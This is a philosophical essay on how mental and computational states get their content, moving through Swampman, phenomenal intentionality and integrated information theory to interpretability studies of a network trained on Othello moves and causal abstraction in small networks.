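A road map, together with its user, meets all four conditions. Facchin argues in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* that simple detectors can also meet them. He thinks it obvious that such detectors don't represent anything, so he concludes that the four conditions aren't enough to make something a representation.

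He begins with a thermostat. Its metal strip gets longer as the room gets warmer, so the order of the lengths matches the order of the temperatures. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski had already replied that this similarity plays no part in making the thermostat work. We could alter the strip so that its shape at 33 °C was closer to its shape at 17 °C than to its shape at 34 °C. If each shape still switched the furnace correctly, the thermostat would work as before.

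Facchin answers that another similarity does matter. If the temperature goes from 17 °C to 33 °C and then to 34 °C, the strip has to go through the corresponding states in the same order and at the same times. Otherwise it will be in the wrong state at some point and the furnace will switch wrongly. Every detector depends on a match of this kind.

The match is real, but it isn't a further cause of the thermostat's success. The strip's response to each temperature determines the order of its states. We can't change the order while leaving the responses alone, so no intervention could show that the order makes a difference of its own. In the rat, we can at least try to change the relations between the cells while each goes on responding to its own place, and Joshi and colleagues did something like it. Firing together is itself a relation in time, so it would be a mistake to exclude such relations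 altogether, and this reply doesn't.

Facchin's other examples are harder to dismiss. One is a smoke detector in a building where fires leave heavy fumes near the floor, out of the detector's reach. An engineer adds a capacitor that charges while the fire burns and then slowly discharges, keeping the alarm ringing after the fire is out. A longer fire leaves more fumes and more charge, so the capacitor keeps track of fumes that never touch the device. With a timer and a heat sensor, the device can also cancel false alarms. Facchin says the capacitor then meets all four conditions, though it is plainly just a battery.

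One response is to accept that the capacitor represents the fumes in a very simple way. Alex Morgan has argued that detectors and structural representations are not fundamentally different, as have Gregory Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro. Facchin objects that we can fully understand how the device works without mentioning representation, and that the extra circuit, which detects errors, doesn't change what the capacitor does. But if we knew enough, we could also describe a rat's neurons without mentioning representation. A better response is that the capacitor has only one quantity, which falls at a fixed rate, while the rat can combine the relations between the same four cells in different ways to get from any place on the ring to any other. This is a difference of degree, so a defender of structural accounts may have to admit there is no sharp line between a capacitor that tracks fumes and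 a map.

### What structure adds to causes and use

Facchin's objection concerns whether these states represent anything, whereas the indeterminacy argument concerns which thing they represent. Structure settles less of that second question than the idea of a map in the head suggests. On the ring, it reduced 24 assignments to eight, but only because we had already decided that the domain was the places on the track and the relation was adjacency. Without those decisions, Newman's objection applies and structure excludes almost nothing. Causes and use connect the cells to these places rather than to the seasons, and they can also select one assignment from the eight.

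It doesn't follow that structure is redundant. Once two neighbouring cells are tied to their places, the firing pattern determines the places of the other two. More importantly, the map has contents that no single cell has. Cell 1 may represent the feeder and cell 2 the lamp, but neither represents the feeder as being *next to* the lamp. If anything in the rat's brain has that content, it is the fact that the two cells fire together. The map can therefore be wrong in a way that a set of separate detectors can't. If someone walls off the gap between the feeder and the ramp while the rat is asleep, every cell will still fire in its usual place the next morning, but the map will be wrong about how to get from one to the other.

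That content may also be indeterminate. On an open track, the rat can get quickly between places that are close together, and it usually visits one just after the other. So two cells firing together could mean that their places are near each other, that the journey between them is short, or that the rat tends to visit one after the other. The wall distinguishes these possibilities, because the feeder and the ramp are still close in space but no longer a short run apart. If the two cells stopped firing together once the rat had explored the new layout, that would be a reason to think the map represented routes rather than distances. On an account like Shea's, it would also matter which of these relations explains how the rat has been getting its food. If the relations have always occurred together, and the rat has never needed to distinguish them, there may be no fact about which one its map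 represents.

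## A duplicate without a history: whether consciousness fixes content

The rat's cells represent places partly because the rat explored its track and natural selection shaped its ancestors' brains. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined a creature with the right kind of brain and no past. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. His body breaks down into its elements, and by coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him, built from different molecules. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices anything odd.

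Davidson argued that Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and can't mean what Davidson means by "house", because he never learned the word. Davidson concluded that Swampman has no thoughts.

If content depends on a history of selection or learning, Davidson is right that Swampman has no thoughts, at least in its first moments. If content is fixed internally, Swampman's brain states immediately have whatever content Davidson's had just before the lightning struck. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which philosophers who want to explain content naturalistically gave Swampman as their main reason for not adopting a functional account.

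### Accepting that Swampman doesn't think

Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, accepts the result, which she had reached with a similar example in 1984. She denies that the dispute is only about whether to call what Swampman does "thinking", even though everyone agrees about what he will do. Sciences, she says, study real kinds, groups whose members are alike for a reason, so that examining a few teaches us about the rest. A student who dissects one frog learns about other frogs because they all inherited copies of the same ancestors' genes. Davidson resembles other people for a reason of this sort, and he resembles Swampman because they have the same inner structure. But no single reason connects Swampman with other people, so human psychology doesn't apply to him. Nor can any part of him work properly or improperly. Millikan says that if his brain would make good soup, making soup is as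 much its function as thinking is.

Richmond (2025), in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, agrees that Swampman can't serve as an example of a creature with representations, but thinks we can still use Swampman to find out what psychological explanations depend on. Suppose a physics student believes that quantum mechanics works only when a conscious being is observing. Her teacher could ask her to imagine a laboratory that pops into existence in a universe without conscious beings. The theory would explain the results there just as well, so the explanation doesn't depend on consciousness. Neuroscientists reason similarly when they disable part of an animal's brain and find that the animal can still do a task. With Swampman, we remove history and see whether our psychological explanations still work.

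Some explanations that appeal to representation seem to work for Swampman. A neuroscientist could explain how he gets from the swamp to Davidson's house by saying that activity in his hippocampus corresponds to the layout of the roads and that his brain uses this correspondence. The correspondence is a coincidence, but it still explains why he arrives. Explaining failure is harder. If Swampman walks into the neighbours' kitchen, we want to say he has made a mistake, and Millikan would ask what makes it one. The obvious answer is that he would turn round and leave once he saw the wallpaper.

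Millikan argues that such dispositions can't determine what his thoughts refer to. Suppose we say that one of Swampman's thoughts is about Davidson's wife because he tends to have it when he meets her. He may also have it when he sees her sister Elise, and never discover the difference. If we count only his actual encounters, the one with Elise counts too. If we count possible encounters, we have to say which ones, since in some of them his wife wears a disguise and in others a lookalike has moved to town. It doesn't help to count only normal conditions, because Swampman never learned to recognise anyone, so we can't ask about the conditions in which he learned to recognise her, as we can for Davidson.

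This is an indeterminacy argument against the view that a system's dispositions and present surroundings fix its content. It is convincing for thoughts about a particular woman, but it does not count against the view that Swampman's experiences already have content, regardless of his dispositions.

Nicholas Shea gives a milder version of the historical reply. Landau and Keren (2026) report in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that he accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but holds that Swampman's internal states acquire content as he learns from feedback and his successful behaviour stabilises. After a week of walking home, the states that guide him would represent the route. Other contents would presumably take longer. Millikan points out that a person may never use the thought of molybdenum, so Swampman's thought of it might never acquire content.

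This is easier to accept about molybdenum than about the swamp. Swampman starts with a brain like that of someone who was standing beside a tree a second ago. If he is conscious, it presumably seems to him that he is surrounded by mud and trees and that there has just been a bright flash. On Shea's account, these experiences don't yet have settled content.

### Content from experience

Philosophers who believe in phenomenal intentionality reject this. They hold that some states have content simply because of what it is like to be in them. Someone who has the experience of seeing a red cube thereby represents a red cube, whatever her past or surroundings. Most also hold that all other content depends at least partly on this kind.

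Horgan and Tienson argue that content fixed by consciousness extends from perception to much of the mind. Two beings who have had the same experiences all their lives will represent the same scenes, accept the same things about them, and so share many other beliefs. Swampman doesn't quite fit the argument, because he has had none of Davidson's earlier experiences. But his present experiences would still have content, and he would have feelings of remembering and accepting things.

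John Searle reached a similar view by considering the aspects under which we think of things. Lois Lane can think of the same man as Superman or as Clark Kent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simplified version of the argument:

1. Every state with content represents things under some aspect.
2. Only conscious states, and dispositions to have conscious states, represent things under an aspect.
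3. So every state with content is either conscious or a disposition to have a conscious state.

Searle supports the second premise by claiming that no unconscious physical or functional facts could determine an aspect. This is doubtful in Lois's case. If she is falling from a building, she will shout for Superman and not for Clark Kent. Her thoughts about Superman and her thoughts about Clark Kent lead to different actions because they connect with different beliefs, and a functional theorist can use these differences without mentioning consciousness. Robert Van Gulick objects that Searle's notion of an aspect already includes consciousness, which would explain why the premise seems obvious to Searle. Martin Davies suggests that Searle may be right about one kind of content while cognitive science uses another.

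Ordinary unconscious beliefs are also a problem for Searle's conclusion. An employer may sincerely think, whenever the question comes up, that women are as capable as men, and still reject every woman who applies. It is natural to say that he has an unconscious sexist belief, even though he isn't disposed to think it consciously.

### Whether the experience of thinking "plus" excludes quus

Terence Horgan and George Graham argue that only consciousness can make thoughts determinate. They claim that we definitely think of addition and not of quus, the function that gives 5 for large numbers, and that no physical or functional facts about us establish this. They conclude that what it is like to think of addition must establish it.

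This requires thoughts to have distinctive feels that are more than images or inner speech. Defenders offer pairs of cases as evidence. For instance, "visiting relatives can be boring" may be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. A reader who switches between the two readings may notice a change in her experience, though the words in her head are the same. Critics reply that images or emotions could explain the change. Robert Wilson instead kept the thought the same and varied the experience. He thought that George Bush was President, first with television pictures of a speech in mind and then, after a break, with no particular experience he could detect.

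Even if thoughts have distinctive feels, these may not be specific enough to fix what the thoughts mean. We can test this by rerunning the indeterminacy argument with facts about experience in place of physical facts. Suppose that Ann means addition by "+", while Beth means skaddition, which differs from addition only in giving 5 for numbers too large for anyone to add. Both work out 68 + 57 with the same images and the same confidence. Neither is thinking about whether there is an exception for huge numbers. If their experiences are the same, experience doesn't determine which function they mean.

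Horgan and Graham have to say that the experiences differ. But the evidence from the ambiguous phrase "visiting relatives" came from people who could switch between two readings and compare them, and nobody can switch between Ann's understanding of "+" and Beth's. We can compare thinking of addition with thinking of the *definition* of skaddition, but the definition includes an exception that doesn't come up in Beth's ordinary sums.

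Defenders who identify content with experience can answer, much as Feser does about concepts, that Ann's experience *is* a thought of addition and so leaves nothing to reinterpret. This makes it possible for experience to exclude skaddition, but gives us no reason to believe that Ann's does. She and Beth would describe their experiences in the same words. The main reason to think their experiences differ is the assumption that Ann's thought is perfectly determinate, an assumption James Ross's argument about adding machines also relies on.

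The argument from determinacy leads to dualism, which also raises a problem about Swampman. If experience is something beyond the physical facts, a perfect physical copy of Davidson might not have it. Defenders can appeal to a law of nature that gives the same experiences to anyone with the same brain, but then Swampman's experiences depend on that law as well as on his physical makeup.

Adam Pautz holds that a person's sensory experiences and their causal roles inside her determine what it is rational for her to believe, and that this determines the internal content of her beliefs. His account doesn't rely on the feel of abstract thoughts. Perhaps it is irrational to interpret someone's sums as following a rule with a pointless exception. Norms of rationality would then exclude skaddition, so Ann would mean addition, and experience would contribute only by helping to ground those norms.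 This seems more promising than a special feeling for each function, though a critic could accept the norms and deny that they depend on consciousness.

Angela Mendelovici thinks that the experience of thinking is too thin to fix most of the contents we attribute to thoughts. She also holds that only experience gives a state genuine content, so on her view thoughts have these richer contents only in a looser sense. The experience of thinking "plus" then needn't exclude quus. But much of what we ordinarily say people think also isn't, strictly speaking, what their thoughts are about.

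### Whether experience reaches particular things

Alice has a brother called Bob. On a distant copy of Earth, Twin Alice has had exactly the same experiences all her life and has her own brother called Bob. When each thinks "Bob is happy", Alice's thought seems to be about her brother and Twin Alice's about her own. Since their experiences are the same, experience alone can't explain the difference.

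Horgan and Tienson reply that such thoughts have two contents. Both women share the first, which is roughly that the person with certain Bob-like characteristics is happy. The second depends on the first and on the thinker's surroundings. Katalin Farkas thinks the shared content is enough. Like the sentence "it is raining here", it is true or false only in a context, and the two women are in different contexts.

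On the view that there are two contents, Swampman can't think about Davidson's wife the way Davidson did. When he seems to remember his wedding, his experience may represent a woman he married, but he hasn't married anyone, and no past contact links his thought to Davidson's wife in particular. So Davidson was right about some of Swampman's thoughts, even if experience gives Swampman others.

Philosophers also disagree about whether experience alone can be accurate or inaccurate. Charles Siewert argues that it can. If it looks to you as if there is something X-shaped in front of you, then an X-shaped thing in that position would make you right, and nobody has to interpret your experience first. David Papineau disagrees. He holds that experiences correlate with things in the world but don't have truth conditions simply because of what they are like (Mendelovici 2023, *Truth and Content in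 Sensory Experience*). If he is right, then until something else gives Swampman's experiences content, his first view of the swamp isn't accurate and a hallucination wouldn't be inaccurate.

Papineau can look to causes or functions for what is missing. Woodward objects that causal relations alone can't make one thing be about another. Other philosophers deny that content has to involve a relation to anything outside the thinker, since one can think about Bigfoot and there is presumably no Bigfoot to be related to. Bourget and Mendelovici's *Is Intentionality a Relation?* discusses three views, one of which is that contents are aspects of mental states themselves. This view easily explains thoughts about Bigfoot, but it makes thoughts about real brothers harder to explain.

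### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory makes a more precise claim about internally fixed content. It identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects inside a system. Roughly, the present state of each group of parts limits what the system could have been doing just before and what it could do next, and these constraints overlap. To be conscious, the system must also form a whole that can't be reduced to separate parts. Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024), in *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, say that this structure is both how the experience feels and what it means to the subject.

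Mayner and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated systems, B1 and B2. Each has a row of eight sensors and 13 units that can be on or off. Eight of the units copy the sensors, four detect patterns, and the last comes on if any of those four does. B1's pattern detectors respond when two or three neighbouring sensors are on and the sensors on either side are off. B2's respond when a single sensor is on or three in a row are. When three neighbouring sensors come on, all 13 units can end up in the same states in both systems. But the causal structures differ, because the detectors would have responded differently to other inputs. Mayner and colleagues conclude that B1 interprets the input as a "segment" and B2 as a "centered odd" pattern.

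This is a good reason to deny that a pattern of activity has meaning by itself, but it doesn't show that the causal structure has meaning. The researchers calculated only part of each structure, because a full calculation wasn't feasible even for 13 units, and they assumed that the systems were irreducible. They also assumed that the structure is identical to experience, as the theory claims, which no simulation of this kind could test.

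To answer the indeterminacy argument, Mayner and colleagues would have to show that a given structure fits only one meaning. The name "segment" comes from B1's designers. If its eight sensors detected neighbouring musical pitches instead of neighbouring places, its internal structure would be the same. Mayner and colleagues would presumably say that B1 would then experience the notes as spatial, since they hold that it would experience even random noise as extended in space. They cite earlier arguments that the structure matches features of experienced space, such as the way regions overlap and contain one another, but ranges of pitch also overlap and contain one another. They still need to explain why this structure should feel like space, beyond the fact that it shares a pattern with space.

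It would also have to show that meaning in this sense can be mistaken. Mayner and colleagues put B1 in three environments. In the first, a process regularly switches on three neighbouring sensors. In the second, processes switch on only two at a time but sometimes overlap to make three. In the third, the sensors come on at random. Three in a row can have the same effect on B1 in every environment, so on their theory it has the same meaning, though only the first environment contains a process for it to represent. They accept this and compare the link between experience and the world to an adaptation that works well enough. But we can't say whether B1 is wrong in the other two environments until we know whether its state is about the sensors, which are on, or about whatever switched them on. We faced the same question over whether the frog's signal was about the retina or the fly, and we can't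 answer it from B1's internal structure.

### Copied and unconscious machines

A machine that came together by chance would be in Swampman's position, so Millikan would deny it thoughts. Her reasons don't seem to apply to a machine that engineers copied from a working one. Copying is one of the processes that make members of a real kind alike, and she counts even the 1969 Plymouth Valiant as a rough real kind. So the new machine's states could inherit their functions from the original's. On Shea's account, design and learning can also provide functions. Landau and Keren conclude that language models could have content without an evolutionary history, though they think researchers still have to show what the models represent.

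If Searle is right, copying is irrelevant, and a machine with no disposition to be conscious has no original content no matter how it behaves. On Uriah Kriegel's version of phenomenal intentionality, an unconscious state has a content if a perfectly rational interpreter who knew all the other facts would be disposed to assign it. An unconscious machine might therefore have content, but only because of this possible interpreter's experiences.

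According to integrated information theory, a duplicate of Davidson's brain made of the same materials would have the same causal structure and so the same meanings from the first moment, but a computer simulating his brain would not. Mayner and colleagues say that computers are too modular, and too often pass signals in only one direction, to support a rich structure of the right kind. They expect that computers may soon do everything we do, but hold that nothing will mean anything to them. This follows from the theory's claim that meaning depends on the physical causes inside the hardware, which implies that two machines running the same program could differ in whether their states mean anything. Someone who thinks that content depends on what a system does, or on how it learned to do it, has no reason to accept that claim.

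## A network trained on Othello moves

In an artificial neural network, unlike in a rat's brain, researchers can record every unit, and can set a unit to a chosen value and rerun the same input. They have especially closely studied one small network trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello. They wanted to know whether its internal states stand for the board, which was never part of its input.

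In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore shows which squares have discs, but working out their colours takes calculation.

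### Activations, probes and interventions

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a network with about 25 million weights, trained on Othello moves. Its input is the list of moves so far, each written as a number from 1 to 60, one for each square that starts empty. The input does not indicate that these numbers stand for squares, or which squares are neighbours. For each move the network holds a list of 512 numbers, which eight layers of calculation update in turn, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier moves. These lists are the network's activations. The network uses the final list to calculate a probability for every possible next move. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the actual next move and adjusts the weights slightly to make that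 move more probable.

A probe is a small model that researchers train separately to read some property off the activations. A linear probe multiplies each of the 512 numbers by a separate weight and adds up the results to get a score for "the disc on C4 is black". It scores "white" and "empty" in the same way, and its answer is the option with the highest score. A nonlinear probe adds a second step, so it can combine the numbers in more complicated ways. If a probe succeeds, the activations carry the information, but the network may not use it.

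Researchers test this by changing an activation partway through the calculation, letting the remaining layers run, and seeing what happens to the predicted moves.

### Recovering the board and altering it

Li and colleagues trained one copy of the network on games from a collection of about 140,000 played in championships, and another on 20 million games in which a program picked legal moves at random. On new games, the second network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one. Memorization can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

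The researchers then trained nonlinear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. At the best layer of the network trained on random games, the probes misclassified about 1.7% of squares. Probes of the same kind misclassified about 26% of squares in an untrained network, so the probes' own training doesn't explain the low error rate by itself.

To intervene, the researchers picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe gave a different colour for it. They had to repeat this in several layers because later layers tended to restore the original colour. If the altered board allowed, say, nine legal moves, they compared those moves with the network's top nine predictions and counted the mismatches. The average was 0.12 mismatches per case, compared with 2.68 for the unaltered predictions. The network did as well on boards that no legal game could produce, with an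 average of 0.06 mismatches instead of 2.59.

### "Black" or "mine"

Linear probes in these experiments had misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced these errors to the labels. They trained linear probes on the same network to classify discs as "mine" or "yours", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. Accuracy at the best layer was 99.6%, compared with 75.0% for linear probes that used "black" and "white".

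The two codings come apart because the players alternate. Suppose a disc on C4 stays black for four turns:

| Player to move | Black | White | Black | White |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour of the disc | black | black | black | black |
| Relative to the player | mine | yours | mine | yours |

Someone who knows whose turn it is can convert either row into the other. A nonlinear probe can do the same, but a linear probe can't, because it would have to treat the signal for "mine" as evidence for black on some turns and against black on others.

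So the activations carry the information in both rows, and a simple causal account gives no reason to prefer either. But the way the network processes that information supports the second. Nanda and colleagues could make a disc count as the mover's own by adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations, whichever colour was moving. If those numbers stood for "black", adding them should have had opposite effects on alternate turns. This change worked about as well as the original method, with 0.10 mismatches per case. They also found parts of the network that drew only on every second move, as one would expect if the network keeps the two players' moves separate. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that this coding also suits the game, because the rules for a legal move are stated only in terms of one's own discs and the opponent's.

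Between 2022 and 2023, the choice between "black" and "mine" was underdetermined. The published evidence did not settle it, but there was a fact about the network still to be discovered.

Nanda and colleagues warn that the natural label won't always be so clear. They imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. Since gravity depends on the squared distance, it is hard to say whether the neuron represents distance in an awkward format or squared distance in a simple one.

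### Harding's three criteria

Jacqueline Harding proposed a way to decide whether a pattern of activations represents a property. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), her criteria are:

1. Information. The pattern carries information about the property.
2. Use. The system uses this information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation. It is possible, at least in principle, for the pattern to misrepresent the property.

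The probes are evidence that the network's activations carry information about the board. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), which also uses the Othello network as an example, notes that this is why probing matters to informational theories of representation. But the information is imperfect, and Fred Dretske's strict definition of information requires certainty. Activations that leave even a few squares in doubt wouldn't meet it.

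The interventions are good evidence that the network uses its encoding of the board. However, Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move onwards, the network sometimes computed the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the whole board, and this became more common as the game went on. Perhaps the network has a shortcut for crowded boards, where most empty squares are legal anyway. But altering the encoded board late in the game still changed the moves as expected, with 0.112 mismatches per case instead of 1.988, so the network can't be relying on the shortcut alone.

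The third criterion is harder to apply. Suppose the moves have put an opponent's disc on E6, and an experimenter changes the activations so that the network treats the disc as the mover's own. The network then predicts moves that are illegal on the real board. This looks like a mistake about E6, unless a state represents whatever board it currently matches, in which case the altered state correctly represents a different board.

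A functional account can explain why the altered state is a mistake. Training kept the weights that led to good predictions, and those weights worked because the activations matched the board that the moves had produced. Matching that board is therefore the standard for the activations, and the altered state fails to meet it. The researchers chose the task, but this doesn't make the content derived, because nobody assigned a meaning to any activation. The first team to look for the code even tried labels that didn't suit it. This seems to be the kind of case Dretske meant when he said that an artefact could acquire original content by learning.

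*Representation in large language models* rejects the third criterion, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still lead to success. The Othello network may illustrate this, since late in the game the board decoded by the probes is often not fully correct at any layer, even though the network gets the legal moves right. This is a fair reason to leave misrepresentation off a checklist, but a theory of content still has to say what would make the state wrong, which depends on what the state represents. A single wrong disc is an error if the state represents the board, but not if the state represents only which moves are legal and the disc doesn't affect them.

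### The board or the list of moves

The activations could represent the history of the game rather than the current board. They carry information about past moves, since these are the network's only input, and those moves determine the board.

We can separate the two contents by finding different lists of moves that lead to the same board. If the network uses the board, it should predict the same next moves after each list. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) reports that the random-game network does well on this test, but that the championship network fails to treat most pairs of openings that reach the same board as equivalent. When experimenters forced both networks to continue from legal moves they wouldn't have made, the random-game network still produced nearly perfect games, while the championship network failed immediately. Yet probes can also recover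 the board from the championship network, with errors on about 9% of squares. The championship network seems to contain information about the board but not use it consistently.

The random-game network's predictions also fit the altered board when no legal sequence of moves leads to that board, so the altered state can't stand for such a sequence.

The converse test uses one list of moves that leads to different boards. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) did this in *MetaOthello* by changing the rules. In one variant, only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line change colour. Many lists of moves are legal in both this game and ordinary Othello but produce different boards. They trained a network on an equal mixture of the two games and found that it carried information about both boards while either game was still possible. An early layer added extra information about only the squares where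 the boards differed.

They also found a small set of components that determined which rules the network applied. Before any intervention, the network gave moves legal in ordinary Othello 48% of the probability it assigned to moves legal in only one of the games. Pushing these components one way raised the figure to 68%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 1%. The list of moves was the same throughout, so describing the activations as a record of that list would leave out what changed the network's predictions. But this intervention changed which game the network followed and did not change the colour of any disc.

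### The board or the set of legal moves

Training rewarded the network only for predicting moves, so perhaps its states represent only which moves are legal. That would differ from representing the board, because different boards can allow the same moves.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, argue for something close to this. They took networks already trained on Othello and trained them further on small sets of games, with each board randomly labelled 0 or 1. If a network groups games by their boards, it should give the same label to two new games that reach the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their transformer, the same type of network as Li's, scored 0.703 for treating the same board alike, and an untrained transformer scored 0.708. For telling different boards apart, the trained one scored 0.624 and the untrained one 0.843. Its earlier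 training on Othello apparently gave it no tendency to learn in terms of boards.

Vafa and colleagues found that all five types of network they tested were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the boards allowed the same moves. When they retrained networks to predict the board itself, the incorrectly predicted boards often had exactly the same legal moves as the true ones.

These results show that the networks don't readily use information about the board in a new task. The results are weaker evidence about what the activations represent while the network predicts moves. New training may build mainly on the last layers, which have to turn information about the board into predictions. In Li's network, the probes' error rate rose from 1.7% after the seventh layer to 4.6% after the eighth.

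The interventions also count against the idea that the states represent only legal moves. Using the same list of numbers to make the disc on C4 "mine" can open up one move in one position, close off two in another and change nothing in a third, depending on the other discs. If the list stood for a change in the legal moves, it would have to stand for a different change in each of these positions.

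A stricter test would alter two discs at once. Suppose F1 is empty, G1 next to it is mine, and H1 in the corner is yours. I can't play on F1 along this row because G1 is already mine. Changing only G1 to yours leaves no disc of mine at the far end, and changing only H1 to mine leaves no disc of yours to trap. If both change, F1 becomes a legal move, because my discs on F1 and H1 would trap yours on G1. Provided the two discs don't matter along any other line, neither change alone affects the legal moves. If a network's states stood only for legal moves, we would therefore not expect the two changes together to add F1, whereas a network that represented the board would add it. Li and colleagues altered only one square at a time, so their results don't settle which of these their network represents.

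### One model or many local rules

In 2024 Jennifer Lin and others published a post called "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics". They found a neuron that fires after a move has trapped discs in a particular way and updates the network's record of the discs' colours, according to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026). *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) extends this work by approximating each neuron's activity with a short set of rules about which discs are where. Neurons that detect whether a move would trap any discs are concentrated in the fifth and sixth layers.

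Vafa and colleagues cite the work on heuristics as evidence that the network relies on heuristics instead of the board. But a local rule such as "if these three discs are yours and that one is mine, this square is legal" needs information about the discs. The network may use local rules both to calculate the board and to work out which moves are legal. The local rules do cast doubt on the idea that the network represents the general rule of Othello, which is the same for every square and direction. But the network could represent the board without representing that rule, just as someone could have an accurate map of a city and still find her way with hundreds of separate tips.

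A patchwork of rules should also have gaps, and the network has some. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during a game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. This is consistent with Li's error rate of 0.01% because that rate counts only the top prediction. They also measured how far the activations move from one turn to the next, and used this to detect illegal moves. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They note that this is only a correlation, and they haven't tested whether changing the activations would produce illegal moves.

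Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the move-prediction experiment with seven types of language model. After training on all the random games, every model had an error rate below 0.1% for the next move. When the models had to produce two moves at a time, their error rates were 2.8% to 6.2%, and 21.9% to 37.2% after training on championship games. Accuracy on a single move therefore overstates how well these models follow the game. Average error rates may also hide rare failures, so *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes testing chess networks with an adversary that searches for legal games likely to make the networks produce illegal moves.

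### Games with the same structure

Yuan and Søgaard also looked for a mapping from one model's activations to another's. They report matching what the models had learned with up to 99% accuracy, without using any paired examples. They take this to show that a model trained only on moves can identify the right positions on a board. The result is good evidence that different models learn a similar structure. But models trained on a different game with the same structure would match just as well, so the match can't show that the structure is about Othello.

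Chawla and colleagues came close to testing this. They trained one network on both ordinary Othello and a version with the same rules but scrambled numbering, so that the same number stood for different squares in the two games. Compared directly, the network's codes for the two boards looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. After a single rotation the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random codes treated in the same way, so the network had learned the same structure under both numberings.

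That structure may be richer than a list of separate squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, recovered a code that combines a pattern for the square with a pattern for whose disc is on it. The geometry of this code reflects the layout of the board, and they could derive the earlier linear probes from it. Structural accounts are based on this sort of correspondence. If the network's processing relies on the correspondence, it may count as exploited in Nicholas Shea's sense, like the rat's map.

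But the rules of Othello fit four different ways of assigning the network's 60 numbers to squares equally well. The four possible opening moves are C5, D6, E3 and F4. If we reflect the board in the diagonal from A1 to H8, C5 changes places with E3, and D6 with F4. The starting discs keep their colours, and every legal game becomes another legal game. The same is true if we reflect the board in the other diagonal or turn it halfway round. A probe trained on the reflected board would be exactly as accurate as the original, and every intervention would have the same effect under the new description.

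No change to the activations could distinguish between these four assignments, or between Othello and a game about rival villages with the same rules. Interventions show what depends on a state, and everything that depends on this one has the same pattern under each description. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) raises a related worry, that loose standards for mapping a network onto a computation may allow too many claims about what the network represents.

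Facts outside the network might settle which square each number stands for. In the championship games, people put discs on particular squares, so a causal account can connect the number for C5 with C5. A program generated the random games, and no one placed any discs. A causal theorist could trace the number for C5 to a variable in that program, but the variable stands for C5 only because a programmer decided it should. The network trained on random games may well represent that a disc at a certain place in the pattern belongs to the player about to move, even though no one assigned it this content. But calling that place C5 instead of E3 depends on the researchers' numbering.

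## Small networks with several correct descriptions

The researchers who studied the Othello network started with a particular description, a board with discs on it, and found that the activations fitted it. They didn't try every other description. In a network with only a few units, researchers can try nearly all of them, and several usually fit.

The descriptions are algorithms, which don't specify what anything represents. They still matter for content because what an inner state represents seems to depend partly on its role in the calculation, and different algorithms give it different roles.

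### Swapping matched states

Causal abstraction is a theory of when an algorithm correctly describes a network. We first match each variable in the algorithm with some part of the network's activations. Then we run both on one input, the base, but give one variable the value it would have on a second input, the source. In the network, we replace the matching activations with their values on the source. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. If the algorithm and the network give the same output after every such swap, the algorithm describes the network.

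Take a light on a staircase with a switch at the top and another at the bottom. The light is on when exactly one switch is up, which makes it an example of XOR, or exclusive-or. There is more than one way to compute this function:

- **Either but not both.** Work out whether at least one switch is up, and whether both are. The light is on if the first is true and the second is false.
- **One without the other.** Work out whether only the top switch is up, and whether only the bottom one is. The light is on if either is true.

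Suppose a small network computes the function in two layers. In the first layer, r is 1 if only the top switch is up, s is 1 if only the bottom switch is up, and t is 1 if both are up. In the second layer, p is r + s + t and q is a copy of t. The light is on if the output, p − q, is above 0.

| Top, bottom | r | s | t | p | q | p − q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| down, down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
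| down, up | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| up, down | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| up, up | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

We can match the variables of "one without the other" with r and s. For example, suppose both switches are up in the base and only the top one is up in the source. If we give the variable for "only the top switch" its value from the source, the algorithm turns the light on. The same swap in the network changes r from 0 to 1, so p becomes 2 while q stays at 1, and the light comes on there too. The algorithm and the network also give the same result for every other swap.

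But "either but not both" also passes if we match its variables with p and q. With the same base and source, swapping the variable for "both" turns the light on in the algorithm. The same swap in the network changes q to 0 and leaves p at 1, and the light comes on there too.

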